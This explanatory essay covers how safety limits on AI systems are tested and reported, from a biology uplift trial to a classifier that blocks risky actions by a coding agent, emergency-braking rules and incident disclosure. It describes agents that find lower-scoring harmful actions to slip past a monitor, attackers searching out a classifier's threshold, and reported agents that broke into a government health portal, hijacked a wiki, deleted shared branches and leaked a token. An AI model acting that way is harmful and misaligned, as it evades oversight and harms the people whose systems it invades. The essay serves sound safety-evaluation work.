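A pump gets a new reading every five minutes, but one good measurement of whether AI helps untrained people do dangerous laboratory work took most of a year. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human help on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off.

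The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

This result is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a regulator had set a limit at a doubling, this result would not have settled whether mid-2025 models had crossed it.

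The results were more positive for intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 stages, and a larger share of the AI group got through 21 of them. These stages are a surrogate for finishing that yields more data, because many more people reach them, and someone who gets further may well finish with more time. But the AI group made more progress without finishing more often, so treating the stages as the outcome would assume what the researchers wanted to know.

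The trial ended on August 22, 2025, and the paper is dated February 18, 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. People in the AI group also gained access to new models during the trial, OpenAI's GPT-5 on August 7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, so the result describes a changing mixture of models. If the help that models give doubled every four months, it would have grown almost fourfold between the first session and publication. Nobody has shown that it grows at that rate, or even steadily. But models in the trial often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and that obstacle could disappear quickly. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make significantly fewer such errors.

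They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial and calls its results ambiguous, especially because stronger models exist by the time such studies end.

The delay makes a negative result less useful than a positive one. If a trial shows that last year's models gave dangerous help, this year's probably do too. If it shows that they didn't, a regulator still has to estimate how much has changed.

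### Four ways to deal with delay

Designers can try to predict the reading, as the forecasting pumps do. This works when the near future depends mostly on things the system already measures, and when engineers can check forecasts against outcomes often enough to correct them. It works less well when something new happens. A forecast based on past glucose can't account for a snack the wearer hasn't eaten yet, nor can a trend in test scores account for a training method that nobody has invented.

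Expert forecasts can also be far off. Before the biology trial, specialists and experienced forecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. A limit set to trigger when experts forecast a doubling would have taken effect. The trial's results did not support that forecast, though the trial was too small to rule out an effect of that size.

A developer could still use a slow trial to improve a fast forecast. It would run quick tests on the models used in the trial, find which scores correlated with the help people actually got, and then run the same tests on each new model. The quick tests are again a surrogate, so they would fail if a new model helped people in a way the tests don't measure.

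A *margin*, such as triggering at one eighth of the tolerable level, requires a reasonable upper estimate of the growth rate but no forecast of particular events. It fails if growth speeds up beyond that estimate. It is also hard to apply to a test score capped at 100%, because a score above 50% cannot double.

Margins also require more precise measurement, because they set the trigger at a smaller effect. The biology trial's plan called for about 75 people in each group to detect a rise of roughly 22 percentage points. The number of people needed grows with about the square of the precision, so detecting one eighth of that rise, which is less than 3 points, would take several thousand in each group. A trial that large would presumably take longer, and the margin would have to grow again. When measurements are slow and noisy, a large margin may leave the trigger at a level that nobody can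 distinguish from zero.

Another option is to *slow the process* until measurement can keep up. If the doubling time rose from four months to twelve, a year's delay in measurement would allow a twofold increase instead of an eightfold one. Slowing can help even if nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, but it has to last long enough to produce new evidence. Anthropic postponed its training run by about six weeks. Participants in the biology trial spent longer than that in the laboratory, and the data then had to be analysed. A slowdown also fails if competitors carry on, or if the danger comes from models that people already have.

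The remaining option is to *make actions reversible*, so that acting on weak evidence does little harm. A pump that restarts when glucose rises can be wrong on four in ten of the nights when it stops and still do little harm. In Page's test, the alarm line can be set lower when false alarms are less harmful. If an operator can tolerate one false alarm per 100 observations instead of one per 1,000, the delay falls from about 14 observations to about 9, according to Lorden's formula.

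For AI, this is a good argument for applying filters as soon as quick tests can no longer rule out danger, and loosening them if a slower trial shows that they aren't needed. Anthropic took the first step, applying filters when it was unsure whether its models had crossed a threshold. Some releases can be reversed too. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. It can also begin with a small group of customers and widen access as evidence arrives.

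Even a reversible release protects people only from harm that builds up gradually. The developer still has to notice that something is wrong before it can withdraw the model, so all four delays apply again. Withdrawal comes too late if one user can do irreparable damage by using the model once.

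## How to test a limit before and after it is used

To choose a sensible threshold, an operator needs to know how often the limit gives false alarms, how often it misses harm and how late it acts. The operator can estimate much of this before the limit takes effect. Some errors appear only once people depend on the limit, so testing has to continue after release.

Suppose a company's programmers use a software agent, an AI model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The agent can delete files, change databases and send data to other machines, and a programmer currently has to approve each risky action. The company wants to replace these approvals with an automatic stop, a classifier that scores each action before it runs and blocks those above a threshold. In this example, its agents take 20,000 actions a day, and one in 10,000 is harmful. Anthropic offers such a stop,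 called auto mode, in its programming agent Claude Code, and some of its test results are public.

### Replaying past cases

The easiest test is to run the classifier on records of past actions and see which ones it would have blocked. Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour could be one source of cases. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

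Replaying recorded sessions shows whether the stop would have caught known mistakes, and the company can try many thresholds in an afternoon. The company should hide some incidents from the people who build the classifier, because they could otherwise write a rule for each one. Even then, the records contain only the harm that somebody noticed. They also can't show what the agent would have done after a block, so any result past the first block in a session is a guess.

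Real incidents are usually scarce. The technology blog gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's results for 52 real cases in which the agent did more than its user wanted. Auto mode missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

False alarms are easier to measure than misses because harmless actions are plentiful. On 10,000 real actions, auto mode's first stage wrongly flagged 8.5%. A further check cut this to 0.4%, but it also raised the miss rate on the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%. The company can use the cost rule to decide whether the drop in false alarms justifies the extra misses.

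### Silent running

The company can then run the classifier beside the live system, recording what it would have blocked without blocking anything, while programmers continue to approve risky actions as before. This tests the classifier on current work, including tools too new to appear in old records, and shows whether it can process actions as fast as they arrive. It can't show how programmers or the agent will behave once blocks take effect.

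Silent running can support a strong claim about false alarms if there are enough trials. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

If a company sees no false alarms in n trials, it can say with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 3/n. To claim a rate below 1 in 100,000, it needs 300,000 trials without a false alarm, which would take 15 days at 20,000 trials a day. If it allows for one false alarm, it needs about 474,000 trials.

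Few stops on software need a false alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000. At auto mode's rate of 0.4%, 300,000 harmless actions would produce about 1,200 false alarms, and a programmer can usually deal with one by approving the action. The lower rate makes more sense where a false alarm is itself dangerous, as when a car brakes hard on a motorway for no reason.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300,000 actions come from 1,000 sessions of 300 actions each. An agent often repeats similar commands within a session, so a classifier that accepts one will probably accept the rest. A common correction is

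effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of actions per session and r is the correlation between results in the same session. Even if r is 0.01, the 300,000 trials are equivalent to about 75,000 independent ones, enough to claim a false alarm rate of at most 1 in 25,000. If every action in a session gave the same result, they would be equivalent to 1,000, enough to claim at most about 1 in 330. The company must estimate r from other data, because a test with no false alarms can't show how they cluster.

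Silent running is much less useful for measuring misses. The 300,000 actions would include only about 30 harmful ones, and reviewers would have to find those before they could count how many the limit missed.

### Planted harmful cases

Testers can create more harmful cases by giving the agent tasks that lead it towards a harmful action, using dummy data on a copy of the system. They then measure the share of these cases that the stop catches, which is its *sensitivity*.

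If the sensitivity were exactly 95%, the chance of catching 59 independent cases in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Catching 59 of 59 therefore supports a sensitivity of at least 95%, with 95% confidence. The test is hard on good detectors, though, because one with a true sensitivity of 99% would miss at least one of the 59 cases 45% of the time. Allowing a few misses in a larger test is fairer:

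| Misses allowed | Planted cases needed to support 95% sensitivity | Chance that a 99% detector passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The company has to choose a row before the test. If it fails with 59 cases and tries again, a later pass no longer supports the claim. A detector with exactly 95% sensitivity has a 4.8% chance of passing each time, but a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Reusing the same cases is worse, because the developers can fix each miss until the stop catches all 59, even if it gets no better at detecting other cases.

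The result also applies only to the mixture of harms in the test. If testers plant ten cases of each of six kinds of harm and the limit catches all ten of one kind, that supports only the claim that its sensitivity to that kind is at least 74%.

Planted cases may also be easier to catch than real ones, since testers tend to plant harms they have already thought of. gu-log reports that auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of the system and 17% of the real cases. Some of this gap may arise because the two sets contain different kinds of harm. But a company that had tested only the artificial cases would have greatly underestimated the share of real ones that auto mode missed.

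Testers can also make planted cases harder than usual. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of auto mode in 128 scenarios, built from four maintenance jobs such as deleting old branches and restarting services. Auto mode failed to stop 115 of 142 harmful actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%). The 81% is a poor estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, because the testers deliberately varied how vague the request was and how much damage could follow. The 253 actions are also far from independent, since they come from only four jobs. In addition, another AI model did the first round of labeling which actions were harmful.

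The stress test is more informative about where the misses occurred. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the third tier of auto mode's checks. A test of that tier alone would not have included them, so testers should plant cases in the whole system, with its exceptions and shortcuts in place.

### Limited release

Next, the company turns on the stop for a random share of sessions and keeps manual approval for the rest. It should start with projects that have good backups and no access to customer data.

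Once the limit is enforced, the agent can react to it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blocked agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to manual approval. An agent might also find an equally harmful way to proceed that scores lower. Neither replay nor silent running can test for this, but scores bunched just below the threshold after enforcement begins would be one sign of it.

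The sessions with manual approval provide a fair comparison for an automated stop, and it is the comparison a customer needs. A programmer who has clicked "approve" two hundred times that day may miss more harmful actions than a stop that misses 17% of them. Anthropic compared auto mode with manual review in several ways, including a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, and found auto mode as good or better on every measure, though the company was judging its own product.

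A limited release is still too small to show much about rare harm. Suppose manual approval lets one in five harmful actions through, which means one incident in 50,000 actions. The company needs about 50 incidents in the manual group and 25 in the group with the stop to have an 80% chance of detecting that the stop halves this rate. That takes around 2.5 million actions in each group, or 250 days of all the company's work. Problems that occur daily, such as a block that stops programmers from installing an ordinary package, will appear much sooner.

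### What the blocked actions would have done

The company has to keep auditing after full release. It can continue to plant test cases at a low rate, and it should repeat the main tests whenever it changes the agent, its tools or the classifier, because the earlier results came from a different system.

Reviewing a random sample of allowed actions will find few misses. If the stop catches 95% of harmful actions, only about one allowed action in 200,000 is harmful. Reviewers can find more by sampling heavily among actions that scored just below the threshold and lightly elsewhere. They can then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

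When the stop blocks an action, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm, because the company can see the effects only of actions that the stop allows. Researchers call this the *selective-labels problem*, because the limit's own decisions determine which cases get a correct label. This can make an error permanent. If the classifier wrongly blocks every command that clears a certain type of temporary folder, none of those commands will run, and nobody will see that they are harmless. Retraining the classifier on actions with known outcomes won't fix the error, because those commands are missing from the data.

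The home trial of forecasting insulin pumps avoided this problem by switching forecasting off on random nights, which showed how often glucose would have gone low if the pump had not stopped insulin. Silent running similarly shows what the software agent would do without the limit, because actions that the classifier would have blocked still run if a programmer approves them. The company should keep the records from silent running, though they become less useful as the work changes.

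One way to fill the gap after release is *later review*, in which a person examines blocked actions and judges what they would have done. This adds no danger and covers the most serious cases. But the reviewer is also guessing, and may defer to the classifier if he knows that it blocked the action. Mixing blocked and allowed actions and hiding the classifier's decision helps prevent this. For some actions, the company can test what would have happened by running the command on a disposable copy of the system. This works well for commands that delete files, but badly for anything that depends on people or machines outside the copy.

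The other way is to let a random share of blocked actions run and record whether they do harm. Suppose the stop blocks 400 low-stakes actions a week and the company lets 5% of them run. After 15 weeks, 300 have run and 6 have done harm. The company can then estimate that about 2% of all 6,000 blocked low-stakes actions would have done harm, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 4%. This estimate doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what might have happened, but the company has to accept 6 harmful actions to get it.

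For that reason, random release suits only actions whose harm is small and reversible, such as deleting a file that has a backup. Operators should not let through a random 5% of suspected data thefts. The results also can't be assumed to hold for serious cases, where the share of correct blocks may be quite different.

The company can combine the methods by having reviewers judge the 300 actions before they see the outcomes. If the reviewers call 30 harmful when only 6 are, they are probably too quick to agree with the stop. The company should then also be cautious about their judgement of serious cases, which it can't check directly.

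### Testing for delay

The stop checks each action before it runs, so it can prevent a single bad command. Delay matters when harm builds up over several actions or when an approved command keeps running. Suppose the agent starts a background job to delete old backups, and the job begins deleting backups the company still needs. A monitor that reads the job's log can shut it down.

To test the monitor on past incidents, the company has to replay the data as it stood at each moment. Every log entry needs two times, one for when the event happened and one for when the entry reached the monitor. The replay releases each entry at its arrival time and leaves out later corrections. After an incident, engineers often fill in missing entries or mark the job as faulty. A monitor tested on the corrected log will seem to detect the fault almost at once, because the log contains information that nobody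 had at the time.

The company must also measure the total delay from the first wrong deletion until the deletions stop. Suppose the log reaches the monitor once a minute, so that an entry waits 30 seconds on average and 60 at most. Scoring takes 5 seconds, the shutdown order takes 2, and the job needs another 13 to stop. The total is 50 seconds on average and 80 at worst. If the job deletes ten files a second, the company loses 500 files on average and 800 at worst. A replay that used the time of each event instead of its arrival time would leave out the wait for the log and show a delay of only 20 seconds.

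Live drills can check these figures. Testers start a faulty job on a copy of the system at random times, including nights and busy periods, and involve anyone who has to confirm the shutdown. As with planted cases, if the deletions stop within 80 seconds in all 59 independent drills, the company can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of responses are that fast.

### Automatic emergency braking

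The US rule on automatic emergency braking is a public standard that includes tests for both misses and false alarms. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, issued the original rule in 2024 as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. The agency estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries.

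*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (current text in eCFR) includes tests for misses. A car approaches a dummy vehicle at up to 80 km/h with no driver braking and at up to 100 km/h with some. Other tests use dummy pedestrians, in daylight and in the dark. The car must not touch the dummy. NHTSA doesn't judge when the brakes come on, so the result depends on the whole system, from the sensors to the brakes.

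In both tests for false alarms, the car travels at 80 km/h. In one it drives over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked vehicles 4.5 metres apart. The system fails if it adds at least 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) of deceleration to the driver's own braking.

These tests can catch a badly designed system but can't show how often a car will brake needlessly on the road. If a laboratory ran each of the two tests ten times with the driver braking and ten times without, and all 40 runs were clean, that would only show that the false-alarm rate in those scenes was below about 7.5%. The test conditions also exclude rain, fog and overhead structures. Land Line, a trucking magazine, reports that truck drivers have blamed false braking on the shadows of overpasses and on guardrails along curves. The rule doesn't cover heavy trucks,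 but similar scenes might well cause false braking in cars.

Manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argued that systems sensitive enough to avoid all contact would brake more often for obstacles that weren't there and cause rear-end collisions. It said NHTSA should have tried to quantify this risk. Toyota added that at high speeds a system has to brake before it can tell what the driver ahead will do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may step out of the way.

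In a second notice under the same title, from November 2024, NHTSA called these objections largely speculative because the manufacturers had no data on how much false braking would increase. NHTSA had no such data either, and had assumed that the rate would stay the same as in current cars. That assumption favours the rule, because a more sensitive system usually gives more false alarms unless the technology improves. NHTSA's better argument was that it expected benefits 17 to 21 times the costs, so extra false braking would have to cancel about 94% of the benefits before the rule did more harm than good.

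NHTSA plans to deal with remaining false alarms through investigations and recalls, which can consider circumstances that a fixed test leaves out. Investigations can be slow. One into false braking by certain Freightliner trucks, which the agency opened in May 2023 after 18 complaints, was still open in late November 2026, according to Land Line.

Volkswagen and Toyota also wanted the rule to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA refused, estimating that the change would cause an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 34 serious injuries and one death among pedestrians each year.

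Manufacturers also proposed allowing repeat runs, so that a car would pass if it avoided contact in, say, five runs out of seven. A car that avoids contact in 80% of runs would pass that test 85% of the time, but only 21% of the time if it had to succeed in all seven runs. NHTSA replied that other braking tests allow repeats because human drivers vary, while this one uses a robot when the brake pedal has to be pressed. It also pointed out that repeated runs on one track don't account for differences between tracks, which is again the problem of correlated trials.

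But the rule sets no maximum number of runs, and a car fails the test if it fails a single run. The Alliance objected that the agency could keep testing until a car failed. The objection is statistically fair, because a car that avoids contact 95% of the time has about an even chance of failing at least once in 14 runs. If the rule fixed the number of runs and the number of permitted failures, manufacturers would know how reliable a car has to be.

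The rule is in force, but manufacturers don't have to comply until September 1, 2029. Despite its title, NHTSA's press release of November 24, 2026, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, only proposes moving that date to September 2031 for major manufacturers and September 2032 for small ones. NHTSA says the technology has progressed less than it expected, and in its preliminary tests, 2025 models still struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking, which the rule has lacked from the beginning.

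Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The rule also faces a lawsuit that the Alliance filed in January 2025. The court paused the case the next month so that the government could review the rule, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

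### What to settle before the first test

The company with the software agent has to make several decisions before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose whatever lets it go ahead.

A test plan needs pass criteria for each kind of error. For example, it might require no more than two misses in 124 new planted cases, no more than 40 false alarms in 10,000 harmless actions, and a shutdown within 80 seconds in 59 of 59 drills. It should also specify how many attempts are allowed and what happens after a failure. Before settling on these numbers, testers should, as Manheim suggests, try to imagine how somebody could game them, including who could alter the data.

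The limit also needs an owner, a named person who can switch it off, tighten it or delay its release, and who is responsible for the result. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends clear responsibility for decisions and some separation between the people who test a model and those who build it. At the company, the classifier's developers therefore shouldn't choose the planted cases or decide which alarms were false.

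A *review date* is a set date for re-examining the limit, even if nothing has gone wrong. Six months might be reasonable for a slow-changing system, but an agent that gets a new model every few weeks needs a review each time. Reviewers should also check whether the limit has moved harm elsewhere, for instance because programmers now run the blocked commands by hand.

Finally, the company should write down the *conditions for changing the limit*. It might tighten the threshold after any serious miss, and loosen it only if review shows that fewer than one in 1,000 of the actions just above it are harmful. NHTSA has to publish a proposed change with its reasons and invite comments, so outsiders can object before it takes effect. A private company can copy part of this by recording the old and new thresholds, the evidence and who approved the change. The new threshold should then pass the same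 tests on cases that nobody has used before.

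## How to report a limit's errors and delays

The detector from the base-rate example handles 99.5% of all actions correctly, so a company could truthfully advertise it as 99.5% accurate. But a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate, because only 100 of the million daily actions are harmful.

Readers may also mistake the 99.5% figure for the share of harmful actions that the detector catches, which is 95%, or for the share of its alarms that are correct, which is 1.9%.

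Counts over a stated period are clearer. In 30 days, this detector would raise about 152,850 alarms, of which 2,850 would be correct and 150,000 false, and it would miss about 150 harmful actions. The company can count the alarms but has to estimate the misses, so it should label that figure as an estimate and explain its method.

### Do counts help people reason?

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, tested whether people reason better with counts than with probabilities. In one problem, participants had to estimate how likely a woman with a positive breast cancer screening test is to have cancer. In the probability version, a woman has a 1% chance of having cancer, and the chance of a positive test is 80% if she has it and 9.6% if she doesn't. In the version with counts, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive,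 as do 95 of the other 990. With counts, the answer is 8 out of the 103 women who test positive, or about 7.8%.

Sixty students at the University of Salzburg worked on 15 problems of this kind. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's written work showed a valid method. Students solved 46% of the problems when the numbers were counts and 16% when they were probabilities. In shorter versions, where the researchers had already combined some of the numbers, students solved 50% with counts and 28% with probabilities.

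These counts are called *natural frequencies* because they keep the real-life proportions of harmful and harmless cases. Counts from a laboratory test often don't, because the test may include a much larger share of harmful cases, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they are.

The advantage also seems to hold for experts. In four diagnostic tasks that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) gave to physicians, 46% of answers were correct when the information came as counts. Success rates were lower in a broader review by McDowell and Jacobs (2016), who set out to reconcile twenty years of experiments in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*. In the full meta-analysis, published in 2017, average performance was 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, so about three-quarters of people still got the answer wrong with the better format.

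*Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found the same effect among 342 college students, but mainly in those who were good with numbers. A public report should therefore give the counts and do the division for its readers. For the detector above, the report would add that about one alarm in 54 is correct.

### Warnings with a probability attached

A person who receives a warning wants to know how likely that warning is to be right. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, studied whether this information helps people who have already seen false alarms. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

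The analysis covered 354 students who played the manager of a road company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in game money, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing exceeded 20%. Most of the students got computer advice to salt when the chance of freezing passed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. The share of false alarms fell from 68% at the lowest threshold to 53% at the highest. Some of the students who got advice also saw the chance of freezing.

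Students who saw the probability made better decisions, with an average expected cost of $1,002 a night, compared with $1,052 for students who saw only the advice. Following the advice at its best setting every night would have cost $920. Students who saw the probability also trusted the forecasts more (2.74 versus 2.49 on a scale from 1 to 6) and followed the advice slightly more often.

In the same experiment, raising the warning threshold from 20% to 40% cut false alarms from 29 to 8 but increased the number of freezing nights without a warning from 2 to 11. Warning less often raised trust by only 0.13 points, while adding the probability raised it by 0.25 points without causing more misses.

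It is less clear whether a probability protects trust from false alarms in particular. In the groups with the most false alarms, it raised trust by only 0.09 points. Even with a probability, average trust stayed below the middle of the scale. The participants were students playing for small prizes, and people facing a real danger may respond differently.

In a later experiment with a similar game, economists found that firm recommendations were better at persuading people to carry on as normal, while probabilities were better at persuading them to take precautions. Firm warnings became less persuasive after false alarms because they had been worded with too much certainty. Giving a recommendation together with a probability kept most of the benefit of both. Explaining how the forecaster had used the probabilities was not an adequate substitute for stating them.

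### Crossed, not crossed, not ruled out, or a precaution

Reports on AI models often have to describe uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold. A developer may say that the model has crossed it, that the model has not, that the developer can't rule it out, or that the developer has applied safeguards as a precaution. The press and the public often treat the last two statements as admissions that the model crossed the threshold.

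Suppose the line is a 50% success rate on a set of hacking tasks. If a model succeeds in 70 of 100 independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 79%, so the developer can say that the model has crossed the line. With 30 successes, the interval is about 21% to 40%, and the developer can say that it has not. With 45 successes, the interval is about 35% to 55%, and the developer can't rule out that the model has crossed the line.

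But a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts also has to go in the last group, because its interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The model with 30 successes in 100 had the same success rate but was clearly below the line. "Cannot rule out" may therefore reflect a small test more than a dangerous model. A developer with the same result could also report "no evidence" of a crossing, which sounds much more reassuring.

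OpenAI used two of these statements about its model GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, it said that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level for cyberattacks in its safety policy. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, named Astra as OpenAI's first model at that level. A reader could infer from the first statement that OpenAI's evidence was no longer enough to exclude the danger, but not that the model had probably reached Critical. The second statement showed that OpenAI now accepted that it had. The two statements alone don't show whether the model or the evidence had improved.

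OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, despite the "crossed" result. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers was given access to the model's full abilities. To judge how much danger the public faces, readers therefore need to know about the safeguards as well as the threshold.

A company's decision to take a precaution doesn't establish whether the model crossed the limit. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cyberattacks, the level below Critical, as a precaution. Anthropic took a similar step with its third-level safeguards in May 2025. Readers can infer that each company considered the danger serious enough to act on. Counting these models as confirmed crossings would exaggerate how many dangerous models exist, and might discourage companies from acting early.

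"Not crossed" can also mislead readers who don't know which wording of the threshold applied. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had narrowed that threshold a month earlier, and the same evidence would arguably have counted as a crossing under the old wording. A useful statement would give the version of the threshold, the number of attempts and the confidence interval, and list the safeguards separately.

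### When it happened, when someone noticed and who was told

An incident report needs at least three dates: when the event happened, when somebody detected it and when the company disclosed it. A long gap before detection suggests poor monitoring, while a long gap between detection and disclosure suggests that the company was slow to investigate or reluctant to tell anyone. If the report gives only the total delay, outsiders can't tell which of these problems to fix.

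In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicines in Australia. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance (unrelated to the American programme of the same name), and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents that the government released on November 23:

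| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |

Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reported the breach on September 24, 97 days after it happened.

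Detection took up to 54 days because OpenAI found the breach only in a later review of past agent runs. OpenAI then waited at least 29 days to tell the agency. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* calls the second delay more significant, but gives two dates for the discovery, mid-August and July. If OpenAI knew by the end of July, it waited at least 41 days. The documents fit the August date, which makes detection the longer delay.

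Reports give different dates for the breach, so an incident report should state the time zone. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), the Prime Minister dated the breach to June 18. It took place between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, when it was still June 18 in the United States.

Disclosure may need more than one date. OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. A company should record when it told the people affected, when they acknowledged the message and when it told the public.

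The first account was also incomplete. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had "found no evidence" of access to patient records, but that conclusion depends on how complete its logs were. OpenAI later disclosed that its models had interacted with several other Australian services, including a Victorian health reporting system for which agents found an exposed access key. The company accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and admitted at an Australian inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). An early report with gaps, followed by dated updates, would have served the agency better than a fuller report a month later.

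Missing dates can make it impossible to judge how a company or an authority handled an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, records that a former contractor uploaded personal data from a housing programme in New South Wales to ChatGPT in March 2025. The responsible authority told the public on October 6, almost seven months later. The database's timeline doesn't include the date the authority found the upload, so readers can't tell how much of the delay came before the authority knew about it.

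Reporting deadlines are hard to check when the dates aren't public. According to Fortune (2026), the European AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, but would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had met the deadline. If a deadline runs from discovery, a company can also meet it more easily by searching for incidents less often. Publishing the date of the incident reveals how long the company took to discover it.

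### How much of the limit to publish

Outsiders need to know where a limit is set to check whether a company has kept to it, but the same information helps others stay just under it. So how much to publish depends on who might game the limit.

With a capability threshold, the developer has the strongest reason to game the result and already knows the threshold, so keeping it secret would only prevent others from checking. The developer should publish the threshold, the test budget and the scoring rules, but withhold the test questions so that nobody can train a model on them. A legal threshold on training compute also has to be public, because developers need to know whether the law applies to them. Regulators can use unannounced checks to deal with gaming.

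Users of a classifier that blocks dangerous requests may be trying to get past it. Knowing that it blocks scores above 0.83 would help an attacker more than an ordinary customer, who mainly needs to know how often it makes mistakes. But keeping the threshold secret offers only limited protection. If an attacker can change a request from harmless to harmful in 100 small steps, and the classifier blocks everything past a certain step, they can find that step in about seven tries by halving the range each time. Limiting repeated attempts may protect the classifier better than hiding the threshold. A message to a blocked user should give a rounded probability for that type of block, since an exact score for each request would make the search easier.

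Publishing the number of misses for each kind of harm creates a similar problem, because attackers can see where the classifier is weakest. A company could delay the details until it has fixed the weakness, but it should set a publication deadline in advance so that an unfixed weakness doesn't stay secret indefinitely.

A company can also let outsiders check later that it didn't quietly change a secret threshold. It writes the threshold and the date in a document, adds a long random string, and publishes a *cryptographic hash* of the document, a short code that anyone with the document can compute but that is practically impossible to produce from a different document. The random string stops people from finding the threshold by trying every likely value. When the company retires the threshold, it publishes the document, and anyone can confirm that it matches the code. This proves only that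 the document is unchanged, so an auditor still has to check that the live system used the threshold in it.

### An example of a public statement

The company with the software agent could publish a statement like this one about its automatic stop. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Public statement, October 15, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The stop scores each of the agent's actions before it runs and blocks those above a threshold, to prevent data loss and leaks. |
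| Period | July 3 to September 30, 2026 (90 days), with 1,800,000 actions. |
| Correct alarms | 150 |
| False alarms | 7,200, so about one block in 49 was correct. Database work made up 7% of actions and over half of the false alarms. |
| Estimated misses | About 30 near the threshold (95% interval roughly 20 to 50). Further below it, reviewers found none in 10,000 actions, which leaves room for up to about 530. |
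| Method | Reviewers judged all blocked actions, 7,200 of the 18,000 allowed actions nearest the threshold, and a random 10,000 of the rest. They did not see the stop's decisions. |
| Requirement | The stop must block at least 80% of harmful actions. The company cannot rule out that it falls short. As a precaution, programmers still approve every action involving customer data. |
| Delay | A separate monitor shut down faulty background jobs within 80 seconds in 59 of 59 drills. |
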